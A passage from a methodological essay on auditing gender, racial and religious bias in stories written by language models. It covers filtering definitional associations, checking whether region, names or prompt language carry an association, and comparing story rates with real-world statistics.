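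Some exclusive facts come from law. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of compulsory military service in the United States, which applies to men but not women. This follows from a statute that Congress could change, and other countries draft women. An auditor should therefore keep "subject to the draft" in the audit and check it against the law of the country in the story, rather than treat it as a universal fact about men only.

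Removing gendered words causes a less obvious loss of information. Suppose a model writes 1,000 stories about women and 1,000 about men, and describes 300 of the women as mothers and 100 of the men as fathers. The filter removes both "mother" and "father" because each applies to only one gender, which hides the fact that the model makes women parents three times as often as men. The auditor should first separate the part of each word that is true by definition from the rest. "Mother" becomes "female" and "parent", and the filter removes only "female". Le Jeune and colleagues avoid the problem by recording every character's parental status as "with children" or "childless", and bereavement as "widowed" instead of "widow" or "widower".

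The same step works for religion. If the auditor rewrites "prays at a mosque" and "goes to church" as "attends a place of worship", the auditor can check whether the model portrays one group as more observant than another. The auditor should also keep the original wording, because a general phrase can hide differences such as that between a hijab and a small cross on a necklace.

### How religious practice fills BADF's lists

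Pan and colleagues report how many associations remain for each group after filtering. The ranges below come from stories by Llama 3.2 3B, the smallest of their three models.

| Type of story | Per gender | Per race | Per religion |
|---|---|---|---|
| One character | 113–169 | 333–436 | 777–968 |
| Two characters | 167–277 | 590–684 | 678–832 |
| Two characters, with the group supplied only through the model's internal representation | 266–332 | 640–708 | 225–369 |

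In the one-character stories, the average religion has about six times as many associations as the average gender. This gap may have an explanation other than far greater bias about religion, because the ten strongest religious associations all concern religious practice, belief or a spiritual state. They include "practices meditation" and "maintains inner peace" for Buddhists, and "trusts in God" and "has unwavering faith" for Christians.

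The other models' results are similar. In the two-character stories by Qwen3-8B, the ten strongest religious associations are all for Buddhists, and most mention meditation or mindfulness. For the larger Llama model, five of the ten are "devout" for Christians, each in a different location category. "Meditates" and "devout" top the lists of "bias associations" largely because religions, unlike genders, have a rich vocabulary of practice and belief, much of which several religions share.

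Other features of the design may also widen the gap, such as the explicit religious labels in the prompts. The scoring rule widens it too, because a concept in one location category can be listed for up to three religions but only one gender. Even so, the 3,341 religious entries represent at least 1,114 concepts, counting each location category separately, compared with 282 for gender.

Race is a better comparison because it also has four groups, explicit labels and the same number of stories. In the one-character stories, religion has 2.2 times as many associations as race, so neither the labels nor the scoring rule can explain the whole gap. In the two-character stories, the ratio falls to about 1.2, mainly because the counts for race rise.

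The last row of the table fits the explanation from religious vocabulary. When the visible prompt no longer named the characters' religions, the religious counts fell by more than half, while the counts for race rose slightly. Pan and colleagues suggest that surface cues in ordinary prompts trigger explicit religious concepts. The published top-ten lists cover only a small part of the results, so they can't show what share of the 3,341 entries describe religious practice. Until someone classifies the full list, an auditor should not use the number of associations to rank categories by how biased the model is.

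### Hand-made word lists

Researchers had to deal with associations that are true by definition well before they began auditing stories. In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) studied word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers learned from the text around it. They wanted to remove the association between "receptionist" and women but keep the one between "queen" and women. To do this, they needed a list of words that are gendered by definition, which their method would leave unchanged.

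The researchers looked up 26,377 common words in WordNet, a large electronic dictionary, and picked out every word whose definition contained one of 14 gendered terms, such as "female", "brother" or "wife". This produced several hundred candidates, including false hits such as "mating", whose definition mentions a male and a female. They then checked the candidates by hand, treating a word as neutral when in doubt, and kept 218.

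A classifier trained on this list labeled the rest of the embedding's three million words and phrases, and the final list had 6,449 entries. The classifier was right more than 99% of the time in cross-validation, but this means little because calling every word neutral would have been right 99.2% of the time. Its F-score, which drops when a classifier misses gendered words or flags neutral ones, was only 0.63 out of 1.

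Bolukbasi and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of words is subjective. They mention "beard", "estrogen" and "rabbi" as difficult cases, since some women have beards, men have some estrogen, and some Jewish congregations recognise female rabbis. Despite the rule about doubtful words, the list of 218 words includes "beard" and "estrogen", as well as "macho", "diva" and "feminism", though it leaves out "rabbi".

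Kaneko and Bollegala (2021) point out in *Dictionary-based Debiasing of Pre-trained Word Embeddings* that debiasing doesn't remove a stereotype if it is on the list of protected words. The 2016 results of Bolukbasi and colleagues show signs of this. After removing gender from the neutral words, they asked ten crowd workers to rate the analogies that the embedding still produced. At least seven workers found a stereotype in each of seven analogies, including "hostess" with "bartender" and "ballerina" with "dancer". All seven analogies contain a word from the protected list.

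Researchers still use hand-made lists. In *Dual Debiasing*, Limisiewicz, Mareček and Musil (2025) used 13 pairs such as "king" and "queen" to represent factual gender, and 219 professions from the 2016 research to represent stereotypes. They edited language models to weaken the stereotypes while preserving the facts. In Llama 3 8B, the influence of stereotypes on the choice between "he" and "she" fell by 47%, but the influence of factual gender also fell, by 37%. The two are hard to separate inside a model, so a developer who tries to "correct" definitional entries in an audit may make the model less accurate about plain facts.

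For an audit of stories, a short list works well for terms that clearly repeat the group's name, such as "female", "woman" and "she". It is transparent and gives the same result every time. But the 2016 list covers only gender, and BADF's concepts are often phrases that nobody would have thought to list. Extending a list with a classifier is riskier, because the classifier relies on similarity of use. In an embedding, "meditates" may well be close to "Buddhist", and "banker" may be close to "Jewish" because of an antisemitic stereotype.

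### Dictionary definitions

Kaneko and Bollegala tried to avoid hand-made lists by treating dictionaries as an unbiased source of meaning. They trained a small network to revise each word's embedding. The revised embedding had to retain most of the original information, agree with the word's WordNet definition, and suppress whatever the definition didn't account for. If the definition of "receptionist" doesn't mention women, the method should weaken the embedding's association with women.

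The method reduced several measures of bias, though some gains were small. In one test, a program chooses which of four word pairs best matches the relation between "he" and "she". For one widely used embedding, the share of stereotyped choices fell from 13.4% to 12.3%, and the share of definitional choices rose from 83.0% to 83.9%.

Kaneko and Bollegala also report a failure that matters more to auditors. Some occupations remained close to the female direction, and the researchers suspected that the dictionary's definitions were the cause. WordNet defined "homemaker" as a wife who runs the home while her husband brings in the money, and one of its definitions of "nurse" was a woman who looks after children. An auditor who trusted these entries would classify two familiar stereotypes as true by definition.

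An auditor who uses dictionaries should look up the group's name and check whether the definition includes the concept. "Mating" became a candidate for the list of gendered words because the concept was looked up instead. The length of the entry also matters, since a short dictionary may define a Buddhist only as a follower of Buddhism, while an encyclopaedic one may also describe meditation. Kaneko and Bollegala suggest combining several dictionaries, and a cautious auditor could remove a concept only if all of them include it in the definition.

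### The contradiction test

The auditor can also test for definitional associations directly by asking whether the phrase "a G who is not C" contradicts itself. "A bachelor who is married" does, because "bachelor" means an unmarried man. "A Buddhist who does not meditate" does not, and it describes many real people. "A Muslim who is not a monotheist" is a contradiction on the ordinary meaning of "Muslim", so this test catches the definitional association that the exclusivity filter misses.

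The test also works fairly well when the person applying it is prejudiced, because people who believe a stereotype usually don't think exceptions to it are logically impossible. Someone who believes that Jewish people are good with money will usually admit that some are not, and a single possible exception is enough to keep the concept on the list.

A description can also go beyond a definition in degree. Even if an auditor decides that having some faith is part of being a Christian, someone with weak or wavering faith can still be a Christian. "Has unwavering faith" should therefore stay in the audit, since the model added "unwavering."

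The main risk is that the judge mistakes the unusual for the impossible. It is easy to imagine a Buddhist monk who never meditates, even though the phrase may sound wrong. To avoid this mistake, the judge can try to describe such a person in two sentences without misusing any words. If the judge succeeds, the concept stays.

A language model acting as the judge should probably write a definition of the group's name before giving its verdict. *The role of System 1 and System 2 semantic memory structure* (2026) contrasts free associations, which draw on accumulated experience or training data, with definitions, which in theory draw on more deliberate knowledge. It adds that when a stereotype links a concept to a social identity, the concept's definition usually doesn't include that identity. A quick yes or no may reflect the associations under audit, but the auditor would have to measure whether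 writing a definition first reduces errors.

W. V. O. Quine argued in 1951 that no clear line separates statements that are true by meaning from those that are true because of facts. If he is right, no test can sort every concept correctly. An audit can still use a rough line as long as it keeps doubtful cases on the list for later checks.

### A separate category for constitutive practices

The contradiction test keeps both "meditates" for Buddhists and "controls the banks" for Jewish people, but a list of findings shouldn't group them together. For each concept the test keeps, the auditor therefore checks what the group itself teaches or asks of its members, and notes the evidence. Practices that qualify go in a separate part of the report, under constitutive practices. The auditor still records how often and in what settings they occur, since the model may overuse them.

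The category should explain why the concept is more common for this group than for the others. Buddhist teaching gives a reason for Buddhist characters to meditate more than Christian ones. "Devout" is different because Christianity, Judaism and Islam all encourage devotion. If the model describes Christian characters as devout more often than Muslim ones, the meaning of "Christian" can't explain the difference, so "devout" belongs with the ordinary associations.

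The category is easy to abuse. Someone could move a common stereotype out of the main findings by arguing that raising children is a constitutive practice of women. No institution sets the practices of a gender, a race or an age group, so auditors should normally limit the category to religions, professions and other groups with teachings or rules of their own. Even so, Buddhist traditions differ in how much meditation they expect of lay followers, and Muslims disagree over whether Islam requires a headscarf. If a group's members disagree about a practice, the auditor should note the disagreement and leave the concept among the ordinary associations.

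The table shows how each method would treat the same five concepts, inferred from the method's rules. For religion, the word-list column assumes that someone has written a new list.

| Association | Exclusivity filter | Word list and classifier | Dictionaries | Contradiction test | Contradiction test plus practice category |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman, female | Remove | Remove | Remove | Remove on the usual definition | Remove on the usual definition |
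| Muslim, monotheist | Keep, since Jews and Christians are monotheists | Remove only if someone listed it | Remove if the definitions mention one God | Remove | Remove |
| Buddhist, meditates | Keep | Keep, but the classifier may add it to the list | Keep if the definitions are short | Keep | Keep as a practice |
| Christian, devout | Keep | Keep, but the classifier may add it to the list | Keep | Keep | Keep as an ordinary association |
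| Jewish, secretly controls the banks | Keep, but the judge may mistake the trope for an exclusive fact | Keep, but the classifier may add it to the list | Keep | Keep | Keep as an ordinary association |

The contradiction test with the practice category gives the best results on these examples, but it also takes the most work. An auditor with thousands of concepts could use a short word list for the obvious cases and a language model for a first pass, then have people review every concept the model flags for removal. There should be few to review, because few concepts are true of a group by definition.

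### When people disagree about the definition

All these methods assume that the group's name has an agreed meaning. For some groups it doesn't, so the auditor has to choose a definition and acknowledge that the choice is not purely technical.

The definition of "woman", for example, is disputed. On one view, a woman is an adult human of the female sex, so "female" is true of every woman by definition. Supporters of this view often argue that the word needs a biological meaning to describe differences in health, safety or treatment that depend on sex. On another view, "woman" names a gender, which depends on how people identify or live, so trans women are women and female sex at birth is not part of the definition. Supporters of this view argue that it better reflects how trans people live and how others deal with them in daily life. Some people think the word has both meanings and context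 determines which applies. "Female" is also ambiguous, since many writers use it for gender as well as sex.

In StereoTales, Le Jeune and colleagues record gender as man, woman or non-binary, and record separately whether the character is cisgender or transgender. A trans woman therefore counts as a woman, and there is no attribute for sex. BADF has only two groups, "Female" and "Male", and conveys them through first names, so if the model writes "female" in a story about Emily, it has inferred that from her name. Removing the word is still sensible, but the auditor should first count how often it appears, to check that the model read the names as intended. Kai, which BADF uses as a male name, is also a woman's name in some places.

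The choice of definition affects fewer entries under the contradiction test than under the exclusivity filter. For example, if "woman" refers to sex, only women can be pregnant, so the filter should remove "pregnant". If "woman" refers to gender, some trans men and non-binary people can be pregnant too, so the filter should keep the concept. The contradiction test keeps it under both definitions, because "a woman who is not pregnant" is not a contradiction.

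"Jewish" can refer to a religion, an ethnic group or a people, and many Jewish people see these as inseparable. If the word means a follower of Judaism, then "follows Judaism" is true by definition and a Jewish atheist is a contradiction, but a member of the Jewish people can be an atheist. Traditional Jewish law also counts the child of a Jewish mother as Jewish, whatever the child later believes. The religious meaning suits an audit that compares faiths, while the ethnic one suits an audit of prejudice, since antisemites have usually targeted Jews whether or not they practise.

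StereoTales lists "Jewish" and "Atheist/Agnostic" as options for religion and allows each character only one, so the data cannot record a Jewish atheist as both. BADF's prompts use the phrase "believes in Judaism", so its finding that Jewish characters follow dietary laws in some negative stories is about believers and doesn't show how the model would portray a secular Jewish character.

Closed lists can also create definitions that ordinary language doesn't have. In StereoTales, a character's immigration status is either "citizen", which includes naturalised citizens, or "immigrant". An immigrant is therefore by definition not a citizen, although in ordinary usage a naturalised citizen can be both. If an auditor found that immigrant characters lacked citizenship, that result would follow from the list's categories alone.

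Before looking at the results, the auditor should write down the definition of each contested group name, the main alternative definition, and the exact wording of the prompt. The auditor should then record which concepts each definition would remove.

| Group name | One definition | Removed under it | Another definition | Removed under it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman | Adult of the female sex | "Is of the female sex" | Adult whose gender is woman | "Has the gender of a woman" |
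| Jewish | Follower of Judaism | "Follows Judaism" | Member of the Jewish people | "Belongs to the Jewish people" |
| Immigrant | Resident who moved from another country | "Moved from another country" | Resident who moved from another country and is not a citizen | "Moved from another country", "is not a citizen" |

If a concept is definitional under one reasonable definition but not another, the auditor should keep it and mark it as contested. Readers who prefer the other definition can then recalculate the results without rerunning the audit. The auditor should also publish the full list of removed concepts with the reason for each, because an outsider who sees only the remaining associations cannot tell if a stereotype was removed.

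## Checking whether another attribute carries the association

An association can pass the contradiction test and still have little to do with the group listed beside it. A model might give its Christian characters little schooling because it often makes them poor, or because it places them in a region where it gives most characters little schooling. An attribute that links the group to the concept is a *carrier* of the association. Region, class, age and the connotations of a first name can be carriers. An auditor who overlooks the carrier may compare the association with the wrong real-world population, or lead a developer to fix the wrong problem.

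In StereoTales, for example, Le Jeune and colleagues predicted that a model prompted in a given language would produce fewer harmful associations about the majority religion of that language's speakers. The models instead produced more harmful associations about Christians in each of the seven languages where the researchers treated Christianity as the majority religion, including English, than in Arabic, Chinese and Hindi. The median model produced about one more in English and 2.3 more in Portuguese.

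The harmful associations about Christians involved only basic education, illiteracy, citizenship and sub-Saharan African origin, none of which concerns belief or worship. Le Jeune and colleagues therefore looked at the other attributes of the Christian characters in English. About 46% came from South or Central America, 48% were immigrants, 78% had low incomes and 42% worked in trades or manual labour. They conclude that "Christian" evokes a Latin American working-class immigrant in English, and that the harmful associations are really about that character. In Arabic, Chinese and Hindi, fewer than 5% of the Christian characters were immigrants, and they did not share the pattern of poverty and little schooling.

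### Splitting the stories by region

The simplest check is *stratification*: splitting the stories by the attribute suspected of carrying the association, then comparing the groups within each part. The hypothetical figures below describe 1,000 stories about Christians and 1,000 about atheists.

| Setting | Stories about Christians | With basic education | Stories about atheists | With basic education |
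|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latin America | 400 | 200 (50%) | 50 | 25 (50%) |
| Elsewhere | 600 | 60 (10%) | 950 | 95 (10%) |
| All | 1,000 | 260 (26%) | 1,000 | 120 (12%) |

Overall, Christians have only a basic education more than twice as often as atheists. Within each region the rates are equal, so the whole gap comes from where the stories take place. The size of the gap is the difference in settings multiplied by the difference in schooling between the regions:

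(40% − 5%) × (50% − 10%) = 14 percentage points

Real results are rarely this neat, and a carrier may explain only part of a gap. The auditor can then calculate the rates both groups would have with the same mix of settings. If 22.5% of each group's stories were set in Latin America, as in the full set of 2,000, both groups would have a rate of 19%. If the rate for Christians in Latin America were instead 60%, the overall gap would be 18 points, and about 2 points would remain after equalising the settings.

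Stratification needs many stories. If 46% of a model's 36 English stories about Christians in StereoTales featured Latin Americans, the auditor would have about 17 stories to compare with even fewer about atheists. Pooling stories across models helps but can hide differences between the models.

### Why this does not clear the model

The model may still be biased about Christians even if the pattern in the table reflects the settings of its stories, because the model chose those settings. The prompts specified only religion, and the model placed Christians in Latin America eight times as often as atheists. A reader of the stories still meets a Christian with little schooling 26% of the time.

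The answer would be different if the auditor had chosen the settings. Suppose the prompts about Christians mentioned Mexico City and those about atheists mentioned Stockholm. The location would be a *confounder*, an outside influence that differs between the groups and also affects the concept. The auditor should remove its effect, because the gap would come more from the prompts than from the model. A setting that the model adds in response to the word "Christian" is a *mediator*, a step through which the word has its effect. Removing a mediator's effect removes part of what the model did.

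The split in the table shows two links instead of one. The model links Christians with Latin America, and it links Latin America with little schooling. The second link may be more harmful. In StereoTales, 14 of the 23 models linked South or Central American origin with basic education, and the human raters judged that association harmful. The second link also affects Latin Americans of every religion, so a developer who changed only the stories about Christians would not remove it.

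The audit should therefore report the overall gap, the gap within each region and the difference in where the stories are set. The gap within a region is the relevant one when a user has asked for a story set there, for example in Peru, and the overall gap is relevant when the user has mentioned only religion.

### How well the evidence supports the explanation about Christians

To establish that region carries an association, an auditor must show that the groups differ in region and that the association shrinks when region is held constant. Le Jeune and colleagues describe the Christian characters in detail but do not report a comparison with region held constant.

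The evidence for the first step is also weaker than the 46% figure suggests. Among all English characters whose origin the extractors could identify, 37% came from South or Central America. Christian characters therefore came from there somewhat more often than others, but not nearly eight times as often. Characters of unknown origin may have been counted differently in the two percentages, so the true gap could be larger than nine points.

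The profile of English Christians also draws on 26,712 stories, but only 828 English stories came from prompts that specified a Christian. Most of the other prompts presumably specified something else, such as a low income or immigrant status, and the model added the religion, so some of the poverty in the profile may come from the prompts. An auditor could check this by comparing only the 828 stories with the stories about other religions.

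The lifts allow another rough check. If schooling depended only on region, the rate for Christians would be an average of the regional rates, so it could not exceed the highest of them. In Le Jeune and colleagues' online table, the lift for basic education is 2.7 for Christians, 2.4 for South or Central Americans, and no more than 2.5 for any other region. The small difference is weak evidence, because the figures cover all ten languages and each comes from a different set of models. But region alone probably does not explain the association, and income and occupation likely carry it too. Citizenship, one of the four traits, is also an odd fit for a character the researchers describe as an immigrant.

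Le Jeune and colleagues acknowledge that their pipeline cannot separate these influences. They decline to build a causal model because they would have to decide which attributes influence which. They consider such decisions subjective, and they designed the study to keep their own assumptions out of the results. For example, assuming that the language model generates a region and then a suitable income could give a different answer from assuming the reverse. They suggest that future work use statistical methods that look for clusters of attributes without fixing the causal order in advance.

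That caution is reasonable for a list of 1,580 associations, but an auditor can still examine a few important ones, since a stratified table only reports rates and readers can see which attribute the auditor used. Interpreting the table requires some assumptions, because splitting stories by an attribute that the model generated can create a gap. Suppose a model sets a story in Latin America whenever the character is Christian or poor. Every atheist in the Latin American stories will then be poor, but only some of the Christians will be. A split by region would link atheism with poverty even if the two were unrelated overall.

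### Matching similar characters

Splitting the stories by region, income and occupation together soon leaves many cells empty. *Matched comparison* reduces this problem by pairing each character in one group with the most similar character in another.

Field, Park and colleagues (2021) used this method in *Controlled Analyses of Social Biases in Wikipedia Bios*, before audits of generated stories were common. They collected 444,045 English Wikipedia articles about living people and matched them using the categories that editors had assigned. For example, they might pair an article about an American actress with one about an American actor. They gave rare categories more weight because two people in a rare category, such as American short story writers, have more in common than two people in a broad one, such as living people. They discarded pairs with fewer than two categories in common.

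Matching changed several results. Before matching, the words most typical of articles about men included "season", "League" and "club", mainly because Wikipedia covers more male athletes. Afterward, plainly gendered words such as "himself" and "wife" replaced them. Articles about African American people averaged 902 words before matching, compared with 711 for the comparison group. After matching, the averages were 943 and 959, which is not a significant difference. The gap for Hispanic and Latino people also disappeared. Articles about Asian Americans had seemed slightly longer than the others but were shorter than their matches, at 792 words compared with 854.

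A control can therefore reveal a bias as well as remove one. Field and colleagues, however, warn against reading the results as strictly causal, because the categories are incomplete and a remaining gap may come from society rather than the editors. The method also works only where good matches exist.

In generated stories, the model assigns the characters' occupations, so matching characters by occupation can hide a difference between groups. Wikipedia editors don't choose who plays football, so it is reasonable to compare how they write about male and female footballers. But if a model makes athletes of 200 men and 20 women, matching compares the 20 women with 20 similar men and hides the largest difference, which is how many of each were made athletes. Matching can show whether a model describes similar characters similarly, but the auditor must also report how often it creates each kind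 of character.

### Changing one thing in the prompt

Unlike Field and colleagues, an auditor of a language model can generate new text. In an *identity swap*, the auditor changes only the identity term in a prompt and generates the stories again. Pan and colleagues use this design with the same locations for every group, so if Buddhists in the stories meditate more than Christians, the reason can't be that the prompts put more Buddhists in quiet places.

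The swap measures the total effect of the identity term, including everything the model adds because of it. "A hospital" leaves the country and the character's job and income open, and any of these may carry an association. To find out how much one of these attributes matters, the auditor has to specify it in the prompt. In the example about schooling, the prompts could place equal numbers of Christians and atheists in São Paulo and in Stockholm. A gap that remained within each city could not come from the choice of city, although it could still come from income or occupation.

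In *BIASEDTALES-ML*, Ouyang, Luo and colleagues (2026) generated about 350,000 children's stories from prompts covering every combination of 27 nationalities, six religions, two social classes, three parental roles and three options for the child's gender. They ran each of the 2,916 prompts five times in each of eight languages on three models. Every religion appears equally often with every nationality, so the mix of nationalities cannot explain a difference between religions. In the stories by one of the models, Qwen3 8B, words such as "market" and "diligent" were typical of working-class families, and words such as "creative" and "garden" were typical of wealthy ones. The mix of nationalities cannot explain these differences either, because each class also appears equally often with every nationality.

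But specifying more attributes also makes the prompt less like an ordinary request and leaves the model fewer details to fill in. An auditor should run both versions, the short prompt to measure the association in normal use and the longer one to measure how much of it remains when the attribute that might carry it is held fixed.

### What a first name brings with it

Many audits signal a group through first names, which can also suggest an age, a social class, a religion and a country. *Insidious by Design* (2026) found that four language models repeatedly placed characters with Black African names in South African townships or on the edges of cities. A story may then mention poverty because it is set in a township, even though the prompt contained only a name.

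Siddique, Turner and Espinosa-Anke (2024), in *Who is better at math, Jenny or Jingzhen?*, measured how much models infer from names. They chose 400 first names, ten for each of 40 combinations of gender and ethnicity, and asked four models to invent a profile for each name and to avoid stereotypes. For Kazuyo, a Japanese woman's name, Claude 3 Opus wrote a profile of a 45-year-old Shinto librarian who enjoyed bonsai gardening, origami and tea ceremonies.

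The researchers then trained a program to guess the group from the profile without seeing the name. It was right for 33.3% of GPT-4o's profiles and 18.3% of Llama 3 70B's, compared with 2.5% for random guessing. Removing religion from GPT-4o's profiles cut accuracy by eight percentage points, more than removing any other feature. An audit that used these names to study ethnicity would therefore also pick up the model's associations with religion.

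The accuracy does not measure stereotyping, because the profiles also included hair and skin colour, which differ between real populations. Siddique and colleagues also chose names that an OpenAI model had grouped by gender and ethnicity, so a more varied set of names might be harder to tell apart. The models date from 2024, but later research confirms that names still affect results. In *Presumed Cultural Identity*, Pawar, Arora and colleagues found that models make strong assumptions about users' cultures from their names.

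Names also differ in how clearly they signal a group. In *Before a Human Reads the Name* (2026), four models guessed a job candidate's race or ethnicity from an honorific and a name. They correctly identified 93.5% of the Arab names but only 45.8% of the Black ones. If an audit based on such names finds fewer associations for Black characters than for Arab ones, the models may just have recognized fewer of the Black names.

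*Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) compared four ways of indicating a user's race: a name, an explicit label, a dialect and earlier conversations. The study used 14.8 million prompts to ask three models for medical, salary and legal advice. In eight of the nine combinations of model and task, at least two cues led to clearly opposite conclusions about whether Black or White users got the more favourable response. For race, the result from a single cue differed from the result for the majority of cues about 32% of the time.

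In their results, the model OLMo 2 never guessed that users writing in African American Vernacular English were Black, yet its answers changed more with the dialect than those of the other two models, so the wording itself must have carried the effect. Tonneau and colleagues recommend using several realistic cues, reporting the results for each separately, and checking what else each cue conveys. They studied short answers to requests for advice, so the effect may be larger or smaller in stories. Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues, in *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, found more agreement among six cues on writing and advice tasks, but the choice of cue could still change the conclusions about bias.

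Varying the names within a group is an easy way to look for these problems. In *Name of Thrones*, language models gave East and Southeast Asian students higher status ratings if they had Western first names, especially if they were girls. Ethnicity stayed the same, so something else about the name caused the difference. Suppose "nervous" appears in 2% to 9% of stories depending on which woman's name the prompt uses, and in 3% to 8% depending on which man's name it uses. A small difference between the two averages would then be weak evidence of a gender effect, because a single unusual name might produce it.

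The names should also be similar in everything except the group. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (2026) used North Carolina voter records to find names strongly linked to one combination of gender and ethnicity. It also estimated each name's typical age from those records and considered all three attributes when choosing names. Such records cannot balance every connotation, such as social class.

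Names do not always affect a model's output. *Invisible Filters* (2025) tested Indian names that signalled region and caste on four models scoring interview transcripts, and found no significant effect of either signal. This is possibly because a transcript gives the model plenty of other evidence about the candidate, whereas a short prompt for a story may offer only the name. The test had only 400 data points, so it could also have missed a small effect.

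### What the language of the prompt changes

The language of a prompt can also carry an association, because it affects where the model's characters come from. Among characters of known origin in StereoTales, 84% of those in Hindi stories came from southern Asia, 80% of those in Portuguese stories from South or Central America, and 78% of those in Ukrainian stories from Europe.

Such differences make lifts hard to compare, because an attribute's maximum lift falls as the attribute becomes more common. Le Jeune and colleagues therefore dropped the minimum-lift requirement when they compared languages, and kept an association only if at least two models produced it.

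About half of the harmful associations a model produced appeared in at most two of its ten languages. A link between rural life and illiteracy appeared almost only in languages that the researchers tie to developing countries. Others, such as the link between women and administrative support jobs, appeared in all ten. Italian and Dutch had the most distinct harmful associations, with 171 and 170, compared with 150 in English. An English-only audit would miss many of these associations.

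French, Italian and Dutch shared an especially large part of their harmful associations. Dutch belongs to a different language family from the other two, so Le Jeune and colleagues suggest that the overlap comes from a common cultural region. The weaker overlap between Spanish and Portuguese is probably due to the stories in both languages being mostly about Latin Americans.

The researchers also tested whether models produce more harmful associations about a minority in the languages where it is a minority. English stories had more harmful associations about Latin Americans, and French stories had more about sub-Saharan Africans and Jewish people. But of the 26 comparisons with enough data, only seven showed the predicted increase, while fifteen showed no clear difference and four showed a decrease. Three of the decreases were for Christians in Arabic, Chinese and Hindi, and they reflect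 the same difference between languages as the earlier result for Christians. The fourth, for Muslims in Spanish, arose mainly because the comparison group included Portuguese, where many more models produced harmful associations about Muslims.

The effect of language also depends on the model. Ouyang and colleagues measured which traits models assigned more often to boys or to girls in eight languages. Qwen3 8B showed similar patterns in most of them. Llama 3.1 8B's pattern in English had little in common with its patterns in several other languages, and in some cases was the reverse.

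An auditor can separate the effect of language from that of region by naming the same city and nationality in every version of the prompt. If stories written in Dutch and Portuguese about people from Lisbon still give them different levels of schooling, the characters' origin cannot be the reason.

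## Comparing the association with real-world figures

Once an auditor knows which group an association concerns, official statistics can show whether that group also has the trait more often in real life, and whether the model has enlarged, shrunk or reversed the difference. The figures from the stories and from the statistics have to measure the same thing, though, and it is easy to pair two percentages that don't.

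### Turning the association into a question

The entry "senior, retired" is too vague to check because it doesn't specify which seniors, where or when. The auditor should first restate it as a *conditional probability*, the share of people in a group who have a trait. For example, it could become the share of people aged 65 and over in the United States who were retired in 2025. Statisticians write this as P(retired | aged 65 or over), where the vertical bar means "among".

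The auditor then looks for an official figure for that share, and for the same share in a comparison group, such as people aged 45 to 64. Next, the auditor calculates both shares in the stories, using definitions as close as possible to the official ones. If the statistics count a pensioner with a part-time job as employed, the extractor should too.

The reference population should match the setting of the stories, which may be a country where people don't speak the language of the prompt. If the stories have several settings, the auditor can average the countries' figures, weighting each by its share of the stories. Suppose 60% of the stories about seniors take place in a country where 80% of seniors are retired, and 40% in a country where 30% are. The reference is then 60% (0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 30%), the share of seniors who would be retired if the stories reflected both countries accurately.

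Many stories don't indicate where they take place, so the auditor has to choose a population for comparison and should also report the result for at least one alternative. *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models* (2025), for example, compared the share of men in AI-generated images of 75 professions with both US and global labour figures.

A global reference can mislead if the characters live mostly in rich countries. *Social Simulations with Large Language Model Risk Utopian Illusion* (2025) compared the occupations of generated characters with worldwide estimates from the International Labour Organization. Llama 3.3 put 15.4% of its characters in a category that accounts for 4.9% of the world's workers, and high-status jobs in general were far more common than in the estimates. Some of this gap could come from where the characters live, since farming employs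 a much larger share of people in poor countries than in rich ones.

Medical text may need to be compared with figures for patients rather than residents. *Demographic biases in AI-generated simulated patient cohorts* compared 250 simulated patients from each of two OpenAI models with the 2021 UK census. Men made up 49% of residents but 65% of one model's patients and 93% of the other's. A census is a reasonable reference for patients in general, but if the prompts asked about a disease that affects mostly men, even an accurate model would look biased when compared with the census.

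### Two percentages for the same people

An auditor who checks the association between "Jewish" and "finance" has to compare the same kind of percentage, because the share of Jewish adults who work in finance can differ from the share of finance workers who are Jewish. In a hypothetical country with a million adults, 20,000 are Jewish, and 10% of Jewish adults and 5% of other adults work in finance. The country then has 2,000 Jewish finance workers and 49,000 others, so only 3.9% of finance workers are Jewish.

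Suppose a model gives 30% of its Jewish characters a job in finance. That share should be compared with 10%, so it is three times the real-world figure. An auditor who used 3.9% by mistake would report that it was nearly eight times the real-world figure.

Prompt design determines which of the two shares an auditor can measure. Suppose the prompts name six religions equally often, and the model copies the real rates exactly, with 10% of Jewish characters and 5% of all others in finance. Jewish characters would then make up 29% of the finance workers in the stories (10 ÷ 35). That figure reflects the auditor's decision to make a sixth of the characters Jewish, not exaggeration by the model.

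Prompts that name a religion can show what share of its members the model puts in finance. To measure what share of the model's finance workers are Jewish, the auditor needs prompts that name the job and leave the religion open. The auditor also needs a separate official figure to compare with each result.

### The exaggeration factor

Suppose that 10% of people in group A and 5% of those in group B have a trait, while the model gives the trait to 30% of its characters from A and 5% of those from B. The trait is twice as common in A in the real population and six times as common in A in the stories. The *exaggeration factor* is the second ratio divided by the first:

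exaggeration factor = (30% ÷ 5%) ÷ (10% ÷ 5%) = 6 ÷ 2 = 3

The table adds three other invented models to show what the factor can miss.

| | Group A | Group B | Ratio | Exaggeration factor | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real population | 10% | 5% | 2 | | +5 points |
| Model 1 | 30% | 5% | 6 | 3 | +25 points |
| Model 2 | 60% | 30% | 2 | 1 | +30 points |
| Model 3 | 6% | 5% | 1.2 | 0.6 | +1 point |
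| Model 4 | 5% | 10% | 0.5 | 0.25 | −5 points |

Model 2 has a perfect factor of 1 but makes the trait six times as common as it really is in both groups. If the trait were illiteracy, this would be a serious distortion. The auditor would see it only by checking each percentage against the real one. Model 3 understates the real difference. Model 4 reverses it, which happens whenever the factor is below 1 divided by the real ratio (here, 0.5).

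Like lift, the factor works poorly for common traits. Suppose 80% of group A and 40% of group B have a trait, and a model gives it to everyone in A and 40% of B. The factor is only 1.25, even though the model leaves out the 20% of A who lack the trait. The difference between the groups shows the change better, since it grows from 40 to 60 percentage points.

Small samples make the factor very uncertain. With 360 stories per group, the 95% confidence interval for Model 1's factor runs from about 1.9 to 4.8, so the model almost certainly exaggerates. With 36 stories per group, the number StereoTales has for each value in a single language, the interval runs from about 0.7 to 14, so it is compatible with no exaggeration. If no story about group B contains the trait, the ratio is infinite, and the auditor should report only the percentages and their difference.

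### The kernel-of-truth model

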